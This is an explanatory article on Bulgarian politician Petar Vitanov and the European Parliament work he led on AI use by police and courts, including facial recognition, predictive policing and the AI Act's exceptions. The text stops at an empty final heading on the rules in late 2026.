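# Petar Vitanov: the Bulgarian politician who led the European Parliament's report on AI in policing

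## Who is Petar Vitanov, and how did he reach the European Parliament?

Petar Vitanov (born 1982) is a Bulgarian politician who chairs the parliamentary group of Progressive Bulgaria, which governs the country and is led by former president Rumen Radev. From 2019 to 2024 he was a member of the European Parliament (MEP), where he wrote the Parliament's 2021 report on the use of artificial intelligence by police and courts. The Parliament is directly elected and makes EU law together with the Council, which represents national governments.

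Little in Vitanov's training related to AI in policing. According to Green Transition's short biography, *Petar Vitanov*, he went to the First English Language High School in Sofia, then studied International Relations at Sofia University and International Finance at New Bulgarian University. From 2013 to 2017 he was on the staff of the Bulgarian parliament, the National Assembly, as a state expert in its International Relations and Protocol Directorate.

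In 2017 he moved from a staff job to a seat in Bulgaria's National Assembly, which he won in Sofia for the Bulgarian Socialist Party (BSP), a centre-left party then in opposition. The assembly's archive page, *Petar Boykov Vitanov*, dates his mandate from 19 April 2017, the day after his 35th birthday, to 21 June 2019. He sat on the Foreign Policy and Defence Committees from 10 May 2017 until he left.

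He also represented the parliament abroad. From May 2017 to September 2018 he was a deputy representative in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), where national MPs from across the continent debate human rights and democracy. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. PACE listed him in its Socialists, Democrats and Greens Group. On 14 September 2018 he moved to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a similar forum for MPs from the alliance's member countries, and stayed until his mandate ended. He also joined eleven friendship groups, which maintain contacts with individual countries. These included the groups for Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Syria.

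These dates probably overstate how much parliamentary work he did towards the end, because by March 2019 the Socialist group had decided to leave the chamber in protest. He had worked on foreign affairs and defence, spent sixteen months as a deputy in a human rights assembly, and had no obvious connection to policing or technology.

### The 2019 election

Bulgaria elects its 17 MEPs in one national constituency. Each party ranks its candidates, and voters pick a party and can also mark one name on its list. Nikolov explained after the election, in *The full list of MEPs from Bulgaria, re-shuffled by the preferential vote*, that a candidate climbs the list only if these personal votes reach at least 5% of the party's total. Most candidates fall far short of that, so the party's ranking usually decides who becomes an MEP.

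The BSP spent the spring of 2019 fighting over its ranking. The dispute was between Kornelia Ninova, the party leader since 2016, and Sergei Stanishev, a former party leader and prime minister. Ninova had sat for the same Sofia constituency as Vitanov. Stanishev was by then president of the Party of European Socialists, the EU-wide alliance of centre-left parties. They had clashed for months over issues including the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women.

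Ninova won the first vote on 17 March, when the party's national council chose Elena Yoncheva, a former journalist and the party's spokesperson, over Stanishev to head the list. Yoncheva won the secret ballot by 95 votes to 75, according to BTA's *Socialist Spokesperson Yoncheva Elected to Top Party's List for European Elections* (2019). Ninova then tried to leave Stanishev and two other sitting MEPs off the list, but after an eleven-hour meeting on 14 April the council put him back on it, in fifth place, as reported in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian Socialist Party leader Ninova fails in bid to exclude Stanishev* (2019).

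Vitanov came out of the same meeting second on the party's list, behind Yoncheva. The quarrel was about other people, but his place mattered a great deal to him because the party already held four seats in the European Parliament, and its second candidate would miss out only if its support collapsed.

In the election on 26 May, the BSP won 474,160 votes, or 24.26%, and five of the 17 seats, according to BTA's *Central Election Commission Announces Final EP Election Results*. The centre-right GERB, then the ruling party, came first with 31.07% and six seats. Turnout was under a third. The Socialists won one more seat than in 2014, but they had expected to come first and treated the result as a defeat.

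The personal votes were awkward for Ninova because they lifted Stanishev from fifth to second on the party's list. Vitanov received 3,601, less than 1% of the party's vote, compared with about 30,000 for Stanishev and 82,000 for Yoncheva. He owed his seat to the list position the party had given him, and he arrived in Brussels with little public following of his own.

Vitanov then became head of the delegation of five Bulgarian Socialists within their European group, which annoyed some of his colleagues. The Sofia Globe's *Post-election acrimony in Bulgarian Socialist Party in run-up to congress* (2019) treated the appointment as a further snub to Stanishev and called Vitanov "a lightweight". That June, some party members also complained that he was too inexperienced.

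They had a point if they were comparing Vitanov, who had been an MP for two years, with Stanishev, a former prime minister. But Nikolov's notes on the new members show that Stanishev was the only one of the five who had sat in the European Parliament before, so choosing anyone else meant choosing a newcomer. Ninova had resigned over the result, but she withdrew her resignation at the party congress on 16 June, according to The Sofia Globe's *Ninova withdraws resignation as leader of Bulgarian Socialist Party* (2019). Vitanov, who could have been taken for her ally at that point, soon became one of her sharpest critics, and the party expelled him, as the news site Fakti.bg recalled in 2026.

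### How the European Parliament divides its work

Vitanov worked on AI policy in two quite different roles, and from a committee where he was not a full member, so his part in it is hard to understand without knowing a little about how the Parliament handles a text.

MEPs sit in political groups, which are made up of national parties with similar views, rather than by country. Each group agrees a common line and tries to get its members to vote for it. The largest is the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), which began the 2019 term with 182 members, according to its founding notice in the European Parliament's *PRILOGA 3* (2019), an annex to the minutes. Parliament then had 751 seats, so even the EPP needed allies to win a majority. Vitanov belonged to the second-largest group, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats.

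The European Parliament does most of its detailed work in about twenty standing committees, each with its own field, such as transport or the environment. The Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) handles policing, data protection and fundamental rights. Each committee has full members and substitutes. Substitutes can speak, propose amendments and lead files, but they vote only in place of an absent full member.

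For each file, the committee names a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's text and negotiates it with the other groups. Both members and permanent substitutes can be chosen, according to Internet-in-a-Box's *Committees of the European Parliament*. Every other group can appoint a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file and negotiates on the group's behalf. Each group also has a coordinator in each committee, who settles the group's position and divides up the work.

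A draft then goes through roughly the same steps whatever its subject. The rapporteur writes it, other MEPs propose amendments, and the rapporteur and the shadows look for compromises that a majority can accept. The committee votes, and after that the full Parliament does. What the vote is worth depends on the type of file:

- On most EU laws, the European Commission (the EU's executive) makes a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text. Here a rapporteur helps to write binding law.
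- On many international agreements, the Parliament can only accept or reject what others have negotiated.
- An own-initiative report has no legislative proposal before it. The Parliament writes it because it wants to state a position, and the resolution that results binds nobody.

Vitanov's report on AI in policing was an own-initiative report. The Commission and the governments can ignore such reports, but the rapporteur has more freedom in writing them. There is no Commission draft to amend and no Council to satisfy, so the rapporteur can call for whatever a majority of MEPs will vote for.

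### His committees and his workload

Vitanov was a full member of the transport committee and, from February 2020, of the environment committee. He was also a substitute member of the civil liberties committee from July 2019. In 2022 he became the Socialists and Democrats' transport coordinator, which made him the group's main spokesperson on the subject.

On paper, then, he was a transport politician, and others introduced him that way too. CERRE's *Petar Vitanov*, a profile by a Brussels think tank on regulation, highlights his work on road transport and doesn't mention AI, although the think tank also covers technology. Green Transition's biography doesn't mention AI either, though a site with that name would probably focus on his climate work.

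His output is a better measure. Parltrack, an independent database of the Parliament's work, lists what each MEP has done, and three of its lists are useful here.

Parltrack's *5 Reports of Petar VITANOV* lists the files he led as rapporteur. Three were on transport laws, one was on AI, and one, from May 2020, was on an agreement with Belarus about returning people who live in the EU or Belarus without authorisation. The AI report, which made him known outside Bulgaria, was the only own-initiative text of the five, so it had less legal force than his report on driving bans.

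Parltrack's *18 Shadow reports of Petar VITANOV* has one entry on AI, for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Parltrack's *69 Plenary speeches of Petar VITANOV* has five entries on AI, with two for his own report, two for the AI Act and one for generative AI. About thirty were on transport, climate, energy or air quality. Many of the others were on current events, such as Covid-19 measures, the war in Ukraine and Bulgaria's long wait to join the Schengen area of passport-free travel.

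| Type of work, 2019–2024 | Total | On AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports as rapporteur | 5 | 1 |
| Reports as shadow rapporteur | 18 | 1 |
| Speeches in plenary | 69 | 5 |

By this count, AI made up well under a tenth of his work. The count is crude because it gives the AI Act the same weight as an air services agreement with Japan, another of his shadow files, and the AI Act surely took far more of his time. Still, it would be hard to call him an AI specialist, since his portfolio was broad and included two important AI files.

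The biggest of his transport files was probably the regulation on alternative fuels infrastructure, which covers the charging points and filling stations that electric and other low-emission vehicles need. Vitanov was rapporteur for the transport committee's report, dated 4 October 2022. The regulation was to replace a 2014 directive. This mattered because a regulation applies directly everywhere in the EU, while a directive leaves each country to write its own national law. Unlike with the AI report, he had to defend the Parliament's version in negotiations with the governments. His other two transport laws came late in the term. One would make a driving ban from one EU country count in the others, and the other would let France negotiate safety rules for the Channel Tunnel.

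His less prominent work on the civil liberties committee better explains how he came to lead the AI report. Although he was only a substitute there, 13 of the 18 files he shadowed went through that committee, either alone or jointly with another. Only four belonged to the transport committee, where he was a full member.

Many of these files dealt with who may see which data about whom. In 2022 he followed the Parliament's recommendation on a cooperation agreement between the EU and Interpol, the international police organisation, and then a directive on how police forces in different EU countries exchange information. In early 2024 he followed a regulation on enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Two more files concerned the exchange of personal data between New Zealand and Europol, the EU's police agency.

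Another three files were about ETIAS, a system for screening travellers who can enter the EU without a visa. ETIAS has to check each traveller's details against other EU databases, and the files set out the conditions for those checks. The subject is close to the questions that AI raises in policing, where software also compares people with stored records and an official then acts on the result.

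The committee's report on AI in policing is dated 13 July 2021. By then Vitanov had already been shadow rapporteur on four of these reports: the three on ETIAS and the first on Europol and New Zealand. He had no background in AI, but he had spent a good part of his first two years in Brussels working on what police and border authorities may do with personal data.

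## How did AI in policing become his file, and what did his report say?

The civil liberties committee started on AI in policing in early 2020, and its first draft came from another MEP.

On 20 February 2020 the committee held a hearing with experts on AI in criminal law. According to Wahl's *EP LIBE*, in the criminal law journal eucrim, the discussion focused on facial recognition, risk assessment and predictive policing, which means using data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. On facial recognition, participants worried about poor data and bias against ethnic groups. The Commission had published its white paper on AI the day before the hearing, and a draft law was still more than a year away.

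Members of the committee also travelled to the United States that month. Police departments in New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, told them they had phased out their predictive policing programmes. Vitanov later said in Parliament that "we" had seen evidence of racial bias on the trip, though he may have meant only the committee.

The first rapporteur was Tudor Ciuhodaru, a Romanian member of the Socialists and Democrats. His draft, which Wahl summarised in *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*, already had much of the final report's structure. He called for humans to make the final decisions in police and court matters, for algorithms that people could understand and trace, for compulsory checks on fundamental rights before systems were used, and for regular audits. He also wanted a moratorium on facial recognition by police.

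Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the file then passed to Vitanov, or exactly when. Both men belonged to the Socialists and Democrats, so the group kept the report. Vitanov may have been chosen for his work on police and border data, but this is a guess.

### What he wanted in 2020

In July 2020 the committee's members tabled 204 amendments to Ciuhodaru's draft. Parltrack's *Activities of Petar VITANOV related to 2020/2016(INI)* lists 18 of them under Vitanov's name, all dated 20 July. All 18 also appear in Parltrack's *24 Amendments of Tudor CIUHODARU related to 2020/2016(INI)*, so the two probably tabled them together. They are good early evidence of Vitanov's views on AI because he was willing to sign them, but he may not have written any of them.

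Four of the ideas in them are worth knowing:

- **Shutdown.** Designers should build AI systems so that a human operator can always turn them off.
- **Over-reliance.** People trust AI tools too much because the results look objective and scientific. Officials often lack the knowledge or confidence to overrule them, which is especially dangerous in policing and justice.
- **Inspection.** Police should buy only tools whose algorithms and logic they can examine themselves. A vendor couldn't keep the workings secret as its property.
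- **Impact assessments.** Authorities should assess the risks to fundamental rights before they use a system. Ciuhodaru's draft already required this, and the amendment added that they could often build on the data protection assessments that EU law demands anyway.

These amendments came from someone who expected the police to use AI and wanted to control how they used it. Another of the 18 described AI as a potentially permanent part of criminal justice. The amendments were mild on facial recognition. In their wording, collecting biometric data (measurements of the face or body) to identify people at a distance "may pose specific risks", depending on the purpose and context. None of the 18 applied to the paragraph on the moratorium.

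The final resolution contains traces of 17 of them, all but a definition of AI. But the demands that later drew the most attention, on predictive policing, private face databases and citizen scoring, came from other amendments. As rapporteur, Vitanov faced competing pressures. His shadow rapporteurs included Dragoş Tudorache, a liberal who wanted police to have good AI tools, and Patrick Breyer of the Greens, who had tabled 38 amendments across two committees.

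The European Parliament's compromise text of 24 June 2021 settled almost everything. The committee adopted the report five days later by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*.

### Facial recognition: a moratorium and two bans

The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), the resolution that came out of Vitanov's report, contains three separate demands. People often describe the report as a call to ban facial recognition, which is roughly right only for mass surveillance.

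| What it covers | Demand | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Police use of facial recognition to identify people | Moratorium, except for identifying victims of crime | Once the technology and the law satisfy four conditions |
| Automated recognition of other features in public spaces, such as gait, fingerprints, DNA or voice | Permanent ban | None |
| Police processing of any biometric data, faces included, that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces | Ban | None |

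The moratorium covers identification, where software compares a face with a database to find out who someone is. It doesn't cover authentication, such as when a passport gate checks that a traveller matches the photo in their own document. The moratorium could end only if the technical standards fully respected fundamental rights and the results were free of bias. It would also require strict legal safeguards with democratic oversight, and empirical evidence that police need the technology and that its use is proportionate.

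Somewhat oddly, Parliament wanted to ban gait recognition in public spaces permanently but left open the possibility of allowing facial recognition, which police are much more likely to use. The ban on mass surveillance covers some uses of facial recognition, but how many depends on what counts as mass surveillance, which the resolution doesn't define.

The position hardened after the draft, mainly because MEPs added to it. Ciuhodaru had asked for a moratorium, and the compromise kept one and added both bans. The wording of the mass surveillance ban is very close to an amendment from the legal affairs committee, which gave an opinion on the file. The conditions for ending the moratorium probably became stricter too. One July 2020 amendment would have accepted "public trust" in the need for facial recognition, but the final text requires evidence.

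Some members wanted to go further, and the same amendment proposed a permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces, schools and healthcare premises, with a moratorium for places such as airports. Others wanted to limit the moratorium to specific police operations. The final version also made an exception for victims of crime, so it was not a complete halt.

Vitanov's language changed more than the moratorium did. In July 2020 he signed a text that said risks varied with context. By October 2021 he was telling Parliament that it needed "clear red lines". He may have changed his mind, or been defending the text the committee had given him.

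### The other demands

Parliament opposed predictive policing that uses AI to identify likely future offenders from their past behaviour, group membership, location or similar characteristics. It reasoned that software can find patterns in police data but can't show what causes them or reliably predict what an individual will do.

The negotiators toughened this paragraph as well, leaving out one amendment's concession that predictive policing could make police more effective. Another amendment had called for an outright ban, but the compromise uses the word "opposes". The objection is to predictions about people, so it isn't clear that it would cover a map of streets where burglaries are likely, provided the police didn't use the map to single out residents.

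Parliament also wanted to ban police use of private facial recognition databases. Its example was Clearview AI, whose database held more than three billion pictures from social networks and other websites, including pictures of EU citizens. The resolution describes the collection as illegal, a word the original amendment didn't use. Until there was a ban, Parliament wanted governments to make their police forces disclose whether they used Clearview or a similar service.

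Citizen scoring was less controversial within the EU institutions. Parliament backed a ban on large-scale scoring of people by public authorities, arguing that it takes away autonomy and invites discrimination. The Commission's expert group on AI had already recommended a ban on mass scoring.

Parliament also expressed strong concern about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project tested in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Travellers answered a computer's questions over a webcam before their trip, and software analysed 38 "microgestures" for signs of lying. Parliament told the Commission to stop funding biometric research that was likely to lead to indiscriminate mass surveillance. One amendment had sought a general ban on lie detectors of this kind, but Parliament only noted that their scientific validity was contested.

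All of this rests on the rule that a human must make, and be accountable for, any decision with legal or similar effects. The rule covers more than the "final decision" in Ciuhodaru's draft, since a police investigation involves many decisions before the last one. For courts, Parliament went further and asked for a ban on AI that proposes judicial decisions.

The warning about over-reliance matters because the rule would achieve little if the human simply approved whatever the computer suggested. Negotiators also expanded the requirement to buy only tools that police can inspect. The final version gives courts and independent auditors access too, and recommends open-source software where possible.

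### The debate of 4 October 2021

Vitanov presented the report to the full Parliament on a Monday evening, and Parliament adopted the resolution two days later. The Commission had already proposed the AI Act, and several speakers treated the vote as a rehearsal for that law.

According to the European Parliament's verbatim record (2021), Vitanov began with the promise of AI, then turned to people it had harmed. Some had lost social security benefits because of faulty tools, and police had arrested others after a false face match. He said the victims were always the poor, immigrants, people of colour or Eastern Europeans. He cited the American Civil Liberties Union, a US rights group, which had given Congress evidence in 2019 of higher error rates for people of colour. He also argued that the problem was not limited to autocracies, because a flawed tool is flawed "no matter who uses it".

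His other arguments would apply even if the systems made no mistakes. If cameras can recognise everyone in a crowd, people may stop going to strikes and demonstrations. He added that predictive systems treat people as criminals before they have done anything, which undermines the presumption of innocence.

Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, answered by citing the case of Peter R. de Vries, a Dutch journalist whom gunmen had murdered that summer. Police had caught the suspects within an hour with the help of advanced cameras and a fragment of the getaway car's number plate. She said the suspects would have got away without that technology.

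The story was powerful but a poor answer to the report, because the cameras had helped police find a car and Parliament wasn't proposing to stop number plate recognition. Her example of child abuse investigations was more relevant. Police in one German state had seized 3,000 terabytes of data, which she said would take one officer more than 2,000 years to review. The moratorium would have stopped police from using facial recognition to identify the abusers, though it had an exception for identifying victims.

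Fabienne Keller, a French liberal, gave the best example for her side. She said facial recognition had helped investigators identify, locate and arrest suspects after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The moratorium would have halted this sort of use, and Vitanov had no specific answer to her example.

EPP members argued for safeguards instead of bans. Tom Vandenkendelaere wanted to let police use facial recognition even in public spaces, with limits on time and place, democratic oversight and prior authorisation where necessary. Jeroen Lenaers warned against letting criminals profit from AI while the police couldn't use it to fight them. Javier Zarzalejos said his group's amendments would require a judge's approval in advance.

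Eugen Jurzyca, from the conservative ECR group, raised perhaps the hardest objection. He argued that both algorithms and people make mistakes, and he wanted honest comparisons between the two before Parliament banned anything. He cited New Jersey's reform of pre-trial detention as a case where AI had made the system fairer and more efficient.

The replies came mostly from the Greens, the Left and some liberals. Kim Van Sparrentak, a Green, pointed out that San Francisco and Boston had already banned biometric surveillance in public spaces, so a ban was feasible. Marcel Kolaja, also a Green, argued that journalists couldn't work safely under mass surveillance. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, accused the EPP of putting its "surveillance dreams" ahead of fundamental rights.

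Johansson insisted that she, like Vitanov, opposed mass surveillance, and said that experts had to confirm each match before anyone acted on it. But the two disagreed about the Commission's proposal, which allowed live biometric identification in public spaces in a few cases. She regarded these as narrow exceptions, while his side regarded them as the start of the problem. The concern about over-reliance in his amendments also applies to the expert checks, since they protect people only if the experts are willing to reject the system's matches.

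Vitanov ended by describing a single mother who works twelve hours a day and lives in a poor neighbourhood because she can't afford a better one. He challenged his opponents to convince her that her children were potential criminals. According to the record, he also urged members "not to reject" the amendments. This was apparently a slip, because he went on to say they would significantly alter the spirit of the report.

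Parliament voted on three amendments to the paragraphs on predictive policing, the moratorium and mass surveillance. Parltrack lists these votes without the results, but all three amendments must have failed, because the adopted paragraphs keep the committee's wording. On 6 October Parliament passed the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. Most EPP members voted against it. The Commission later responded formally to the non-binding resolution (reference SP(2021)791).

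### How well does his case hold up?

Vitanov mixed two arguments. One is that the tools make mistakes that harm people who already have the least power, an argument that would weaken if the tools became more accurate. The other is that constant identification in public is wrong or harmful even if the tools work.

The argument from error is stronger than it first looks, because of arithmetic that the resolution mentions only briefly. If a camera scans 100,000 people, 10 of whom the police are looking for, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alerts and at most 10 correct ones. At least nine in ten of its alerts would then be wrong, even though the system sounds 99.9% accurate.

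But this argument weakens as the technology improves. If false alerts fell to one in 100,000, the same camera would wrongly flag about one person. The error rate might still be unfairly higher for some groups, but far fewer people would suffer from it. Johansson told Parliament that accuracy had improved significantly in recent years. She also said that AI was ten times more accurate than other technologies, but she didn't give a source or say what she was measuring, so that figure isn't much use.

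The argument from surveillance, however, gets stronger as the technology becomes more accurate, because a perfect system would recognise every person at a demonstration. Parliament set out the principle in its resolution that people have a right to correct identification, but also a right "not to be identified at all" unless the law requires it for a compelling reason. The factual part of the argument needs more support, since Vitanov offered no evidence that cameras had kept anyone away from a protest.

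It also applies to fewer uses of the technology. It is a good reason to stop police from routinely scanning streets and squares, but a much weaker reason to stop them from running one suspect's picture through a database after an attack, as in Keller's example. For that kind of use, the moratorium depended heavily on the argument from error and the demand for proof that police needed the technology.

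Even the accuracy of predictive policing is hard to judge. Police data record the crimes that police find, which depends on where they look. If software sends more officers to a neighbourhood, they will probably record more offences there, and the forecast will seem correct. Better software won't fix that unless the data improve, and it won't resolve the objection about the presumption of innocence.

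Parliament had weaker evidence from America. It said that New York and Cambridge had replaced predictive policing with community policing, and that this had "led to a decline in crime rates". In the same paragraph, it had warned police not to mistake a correlation for a cause. But the resolution gives no figures for the decline and no comparison with other cities, and crime can fall for many reasons.

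## What did he do on the AI Act, and how much of his position became law?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, while Vitanov was still finishing his report on policing. The Act was a chance to turn some of his demands into binding law. The Commission's draft banned police from using live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public spaces, but it made three exceptions, all of which Vitanov wanted to remove.

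Vitanov had less control over the AI Act than over his own report. Two committees shared the file, and each supplied a co-rapporteur. Brando Benifei, an Italian from Vitanov's group, led for the internal market committee. Tudorache, the liberal who had been shadow rapporteur on Vitanov's report, led for the civil liberties committee, where Vitanov was now the shadow rapporteur for the Socialists and Democrats. Benifei had the more powerful role, so it is hard to tell which of their group's gains were Vitanov's.

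### His amendments on policing

By June 2022 MEPs had tabled about 3,000 amendments. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), prepared for the committee vote, shows who signed which amendments. Vitanov usually signed with a few other Socialists and Democrats, including Juan Fernando López Aguilar, who chaired the civil liberties committee, and Tsvetelina Penkova, another Bulgarian Socialist.

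They proposed deleting all three exceptions on live identification. These would have let police search for crime victims and missing children, prevent imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, and find people suspected of serious crimes. They also wanted to delete the paragraphs on how police could use the exceptions, including the need for permission from a judge or independent authority. These safeguards would have been unnecessary under a complete ban.

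Many others wanted the same thing. The list has ten identical amendments to delete the exception for victims. Both co-rapporteurs had signed one, as had Greens, members of the Left and Jorge Buxadé of Vox, a Spanish party far to Vitanov's right. Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against the technology, counted 177 MEPs in six of the seven groups who supported a stronger ban in *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance*. But three Swedish EPP members proposed deleting the ban itself.

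Some of his other amendments were closer to his earlier work:

- **Scoring.** The Commission wanted to ban public authorities from scoring people if this led to harmful treatment that was disproportionate or unrelated to the original context. Vitanov and his colleagues proposed deleting both conditions, which would probably have widened the ban.
- **Foreign police.** The draft exempted foreign authorities and international organisations that used AI under police cooperation agreements with the EU. Vitanov, who had worked on agreements of this kind with New Zealand and Interpol, signed one of six identical amendments to delete the exemption. The final Act keeps it, but only for partners that offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.
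- **New bans.** The same small group proposed ten additions to the list of banned uses.

Most of these amendments were never voted on individually. When a committee adopts a compromise, the amendments it replaces are dropped, so the negotiators largely decided which proposals survived.

### From the committee to Parliament's position

The committees debated the amendments on 30 June 2022. One dispute was over how widely to define AI. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*, Axel Voss of the EPP wanted to leave out certain static algorithms. Vitanov disagreed, saying "We want to continue to cover the widest possible area" so that the law would reach practices that could harm citizens.

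The definition matters for policing because a crude formula, like a sophisticated system, can label someone dangerous. Vitanov got only part of what he wanted, because the final Act leaves out software that only follows rules written by people.

In committee, the EPP won a concession that would let police identify people from recordings with a court's permission. In June 2023, it tabled amendments to restore the Commission's exceptions for live identification, which Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying* described as a surprise move. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* reported that an agreement not to table new amendments had broken down, and that Vitanov accused the EPP of backtracking.

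In the plenary debate on 13 June he warned that with these systems "those who want to hide will succeed" while innocent people would suffer. He was probably right that someone planning an attack can cover their face. But his argument doesn't apply to a missing child, who isn't hiding, or to the many suspects who don't know that the police are looking for them. The EPP wanted to allow searches for missing people, among other uses.

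The next day Parliament rejected the EPP's amendments and adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. Parliament wanted to ban live identification in public spaces without exceptions. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) explained that Parliament's position would have allowed identification from recordings only to prosecute serious crimes, and only after a judge had agreed. Vitanov's group, the S&D, also listed bans on predictive policing and on emotion recognition by police and border authorities in its press release *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*.

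Parliament's position was the closest Vitanov's side came to winning. On live identification, it was firmer than his 2021 resolution, which had asked for a moratorium that could be lifted. But it was only an opening position for talks with EU governments.

### The deal and how he presented it

That November, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* relayed a report that Parliament was seriously considering loosening the ban to allow limited live use in return for concessions elsewhere. Negotiators reached a deal in December after 38 hours of talks.

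Vitanov spoke for his group in the final debate on 12 March 2024. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), he called the Act one of the most lobbied pieces of EU legislation and said the corporate interests were "huge". He said he was proud that Parliament had "held its ground". He argued that any shortcomings in the law weren't because Parliament hadn't fought, and said "It's the Council who is in debt with its citizens."

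He gave no examples of the lobbying, though Kim Van Sparrentak of the Greens also called it unprecedented. His complaint about the Council is more useful for understanding the law's rules on policing, because governments insisted on the police exceptions. Companies may have fought hard over other parts of the Act.

He had more success with generative AI, which he also discussed in a plenary speech. In March 2024 he listed the inclusion of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, as one of Parliament's achievements. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, agreed that this had been Parliament's initiative and thanked the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs for it. The Socialists and Democrats claimed credit for extending the law to systems like ChatGPT, but Tudorache had said in 2023 that all the groups agreed on these rules.

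Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. In the S&D Group's *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds*, Vitanov said his group had safeguarded people's fundamental rights despite pressure from industry and "certain member states in the Council".

He also told Bulgarian journalists in Strasbourg that about 90% of AI systems carried little or no risk and the other 10% were high-risk, according to BTA's *Bulgarian MEPs Comment on Upcoming EU AI Legislation*. His figure was reasonable, since the Commission had estimated that between 5% and 15% were high-risk. But it covers all AI, and the share in policing is surely much higher because the Act lists many police uses as high-risk.

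### Did the Act ban live identification?

BTA also reported that he had confirmed that real-time biometric identification systems "will be banned". In Parliament he had been more careful, speaking only of "stricter safeguards". He then gave the rest of his speaking time to Svenja Hahn, the German liberal, who said that Parliament had failed to get the member states to accept a ban. BTA paraphrased his briefing, so he may have mentioned exceptions that the article left out.

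Article 5 of the Act does begin with a ban on live identification by police in public spaces. It then allows it in three situations:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 types of crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

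These are close to the exceptions that Vitanov tried to delete, although the rules are tighter than in the Commission's draft. The draft covered suspects in 32 types of crime, with a threshold of three years. Under the final Act, police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, though in an emergency they can register it later. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, but in urgent cases police can start first and must request approval within 24 hours.

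A country also has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and it can choose to allow less than the Act does, or nothing at all. His remark is therefore accurate for a country that passes no such law, but misleading for the EU as a whole, because any country can pass one.

Some rights groups reject even narrow exceptions. Amnesty International (2023) argued after Parliament's June vote that no safeguards could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens and had been a shadow rapporteur on Vitanov's 2021 report, warned in the final debate of a Europe where police watch everyone while looking for one person. He said the Act set out in detail how to introduce a surveillance state.

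The governments argued that police needed to keep AI for their most important work. The EPP had made the same argument. Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's exceptions targeted and realistic, and Geoffroy Didier accused the ban's supporters of putting ideology before children's safety and the fight against terrorism.

The safeguards don't fully address Breyer's objection, because they limit whom police may look for, but the cameras still have to scan everyone who walks past. This may be acceptable for a short search around the place where a child disappeared. It is harder to justify for the whole list of crimes, which includes drug trafficking and environmental crime. A country that installs the cameras for rare emergencies may also find more reasons to use them.

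### The 2021 demands against the final law

The table compares the main demands of Vitanov's resolution with the Act that Parliament approved.

| Subject | Demand in 2021 | AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Moratorium on police use to identify people, and a ban on mass surveillance | Banned in public spaces, with three exceptions for police (Article 5(1)(h)) | Partly met |
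| Recognition from recordings | The same moratorium | Allowed as high-risk, usually with authorisation (Article 26(10)) | Not met |
| Predictive policing | Opposition to using it to identify likely offenders | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits (Article 5(1)(d)) | Partly met |
| Scraped face databases | Ban on police use of private databases such as Clearview AI's | Ban on AI that builds them by untargeted scraping (Article 5(1)(e)) | Partly met |
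| Scoring | Ban on large-scale scoring by public authorities | Banned if it leads to unfair treatment, for companies too (Article 5(1)(c)) | Met |
| Impact assessments | Compulsory before use | Compulsory for public bodies that use most high-risk systems (Article 27) | Met |
| Lie detectors at borders | Strong concern, and an end to EU funding for research likely to lead to mass surveillance | Allowed as high-risk (Annex III, point 7) | Not met |

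Impact assessments are the clearest success. Benifei had complained in 2022 that they were missing from the Commission's proposal, so Parliament can fairly claim credit for them. But the idea wasn't Vitanov's alone, since it was already in Ciuhodaru's first draft of the 2021 report and several groups supported it.

Vitanov did well on social scoring but did not get everything he wanted. The conditions he had tried to delete stayed in the law in a similar form, but the law also extended the ban to companies, which went beyond the 2021 demand.

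The rules on recordings are probably his biggest defeat, because police are likely to search recordings far more often than they scan crowds live. Police need permission from a judge or an administrative authority to look for a known suspect in recordings, but they can request it up to 48 hours after they start. They don't need permission for the first identification of a possible suspect based on facts linked to the crime, so an officer with a picture of an unknown robber could run it through a police database without permission. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, which partly achieves the ban on mass surveillance.

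The word "solely" limits the ban on predictive policing, so police can still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts about a crime. This leaves the risk of over-reliance that the 2020 amendments described, since an officer may have some facts and still let the software decide.

The ban on scraping also leaves a gap. It targets systems that build or expand the databases and doesn't clearly stop police from searching an existing one, although data protection law might.

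Parliament's 2023 position would have banned emotion recognition at borders. The final ban covers only workplaces and schools, so a border lie detector like iBorderCtrl could be legal if it met the rules for high-risk systems.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

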